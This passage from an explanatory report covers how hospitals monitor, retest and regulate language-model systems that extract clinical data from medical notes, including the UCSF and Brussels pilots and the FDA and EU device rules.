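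Review also takes a lot of staff time, which *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* identifies as a key barrier to large-scale use. A hospital can reduce the work field by field. If smoking status has stayed within its limit for several months, reviewers can check only a random sample of those entries while still confirming every allergy.

### Monitoring and retesting

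Regular checks of small samples can miss a rise in errors and can also prompt needless investigations. Suppose a field's error rate rises from 1% to 3%, and a clinician checks 100 values a month. If the hospital investigates whenever the clinician finds three or more errors, it has only a 58% chance of noticing the change in any one month. It would also investigate needlessly in about one month out of 12 while the rate was still 1%.

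Simple counts over all the notes can reveal some problems much faster than checking notes against labels. If the share of patients with an extracted allergy falls from 5% to 3% over 10,000 patients, the drop is far too large to be due to chance. The hospital should track the share of patients with an extracted value for each important field, along with the share of "not documented" answers, the valid-output rate, the number of retries and the rate at which reviewers correct values. An unexpected shift in any of these is a reason to read some notes.

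Some changes call for a new test even if nothing looks wrong:

- a new version of the model, including an update by its provider;
- any change to the prompt, its examples, the schema or the parser;
- a new note template, such as one that moves allergies under a different heading;
- a new site, specialty or language.

Chen, He and colleagues describe a way to handle such changes. The team runs the new version on a retained set of test notes, tries it on a small part of the live work and keeps the old version ready to switch back to. For each run, the team logs the model, prompt and schema versions, the settings, the results of the checks and any human corrections. This works only if the hospital can control exactly which model version it uses, so it should ask a commercial provider how long each version will remain available.

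Running the old and new versions on the same recent notes also reduces the labeling needed. As in a label audit, clinicians can label the notes where the answers differ and a random sample of the rest. Repeated changes gradually fit the prompt to the retained set, so the team should replace part of that set from time to time.

### What real deployments have measured

The urology department at the University of California, San Francisco, has connected a language model to its research database. *Development and Validation of a Generative Artificial Intelligence-Based Pipeline* (2026) describes a pilot in which GPT-4 extracted 16 fields, such as prostate volume and cancer stage, from each of 1,800 MRI reports. The pipeline checked the output against a schema and retried failed requests up to five times, waiting longer each time. If a request still failed, it put the report back in the queue.

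The pipeline processed all 1,800 reports in under four and a half hours, at a cost of less than a cent each. This 100% completion rate shows that the pipeline worked reliably, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a model that returned a plausible wrong value in every field would also have completed every report. The rate also doesn't show how many reports needed a retry.

The department did not measure accuracy in the pilot, because it had already done so in two earlier studies. The larger study covered 424 reports and found a median accuracy of 98.1% across fields. If the average accuracy in the pilot were the same, about 550 of the 28,800 extracted values would be wrong. If those errors were also independent, about a quarter of the reports would contain at least one. Researchers can compare values with the original report on a screen in the database, and the team still recommends that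 people check critical data.

Speed could be a problem in a larger system. The pipeline took 8.9 seconds per report, so a hospital producing 10,000 notes a day would need nearly 25 hours to process them at that rate. The hospital would have to run several requests at once and test the pipeline under that load.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot at a university hospital in Brussels that put a model into its doctors' record system. The assistant answered questions, summarized records and drafted notes, and 64% of the 28 physicians in the pilot used it daily. Frequent use suggests that the physicians found it helpful, but it does not show how often the answers were right.

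### When extraction software is a medical device

An extraction system may legally count as a medical device, and may then need evidence of safety before anyone sells or uses it. In both the United States and the European Union, this classification depends mainly on the software's intended use, so a model that is not regulated as a device in a billing office could become regulated if a hospital used it on a ward.

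US medical device rules exclude software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including billing and information about patient populations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) quotes the full list in *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019). Billing suggestions clearly fit this exclusion. A research registry that nobody uses to treat individual patients is probably excluded too, though the list does not name registries.

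Another exclusion covers electronic patient records that store, transfer, convert or display the equivalent of a paper chart. It applies only if health professionals or people they supervise created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records, the records are part of certified health software, and the software is not intended to interpret or analyze records for diagnosis or treatment. Copying a listed allergy into a field looks like conversion, but inferring an allergy from a description of a rash, so that doctors can choose a drug, looks much more like interpretation.

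Software that does interpret records may still be exempt as clinical decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or discharge summaries.
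3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Warnings about drug allergies can qualify for the exemption, but an alarm for sepsis does not, because it gives a specific diagnosis and the professional has too little time to review the basis for it. Software that works only with text can still be a device. One of the FDA's examples takes a radiologist's reported score from the head scan of a patient with a suspected stroke and identifies whether to start a particular drug.

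For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends showing the professional which patient information the software used and whether any of it was missing or corrupted. An extraction system that feeds an allergy warning should therefore pass on the source quotation and any "failed" status. If it passed on only a blank field, the professional could not know that the software had failed to extract the allergy.

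The guidance is not legally binding, and the policy may change. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy. The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Public comments were due by October 19, and the FDA received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

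In the European Union, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025) explains how to apply this test, but it is not legally binding. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) notes that the result depends almost entirely on what the maker claims the software does, not on how it works. A billing tool therefore does not become a device just because it uses a language model. Software meant only for epidemiological studies or registers is also outside the rules, because it does not serve individual patients. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually belongs to class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, or higher, and an outside body must assess it.

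The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which can include AI in medical devices, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A hospital that buys a system now will probably still be using it when the duties take effect, so it should ask how the supplier plans to comply.

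Researchers who publish their results can follow TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist for studies of language models in health care that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. It mainly helps hospitals by making other people's results easier to judge, because a study that follows it should identify the model version, the prompts, the data and the role of human reviewers. The checklist is not a legal requirement or a safety standard, and a study could report every item and still describe a system too inaccurate to use.
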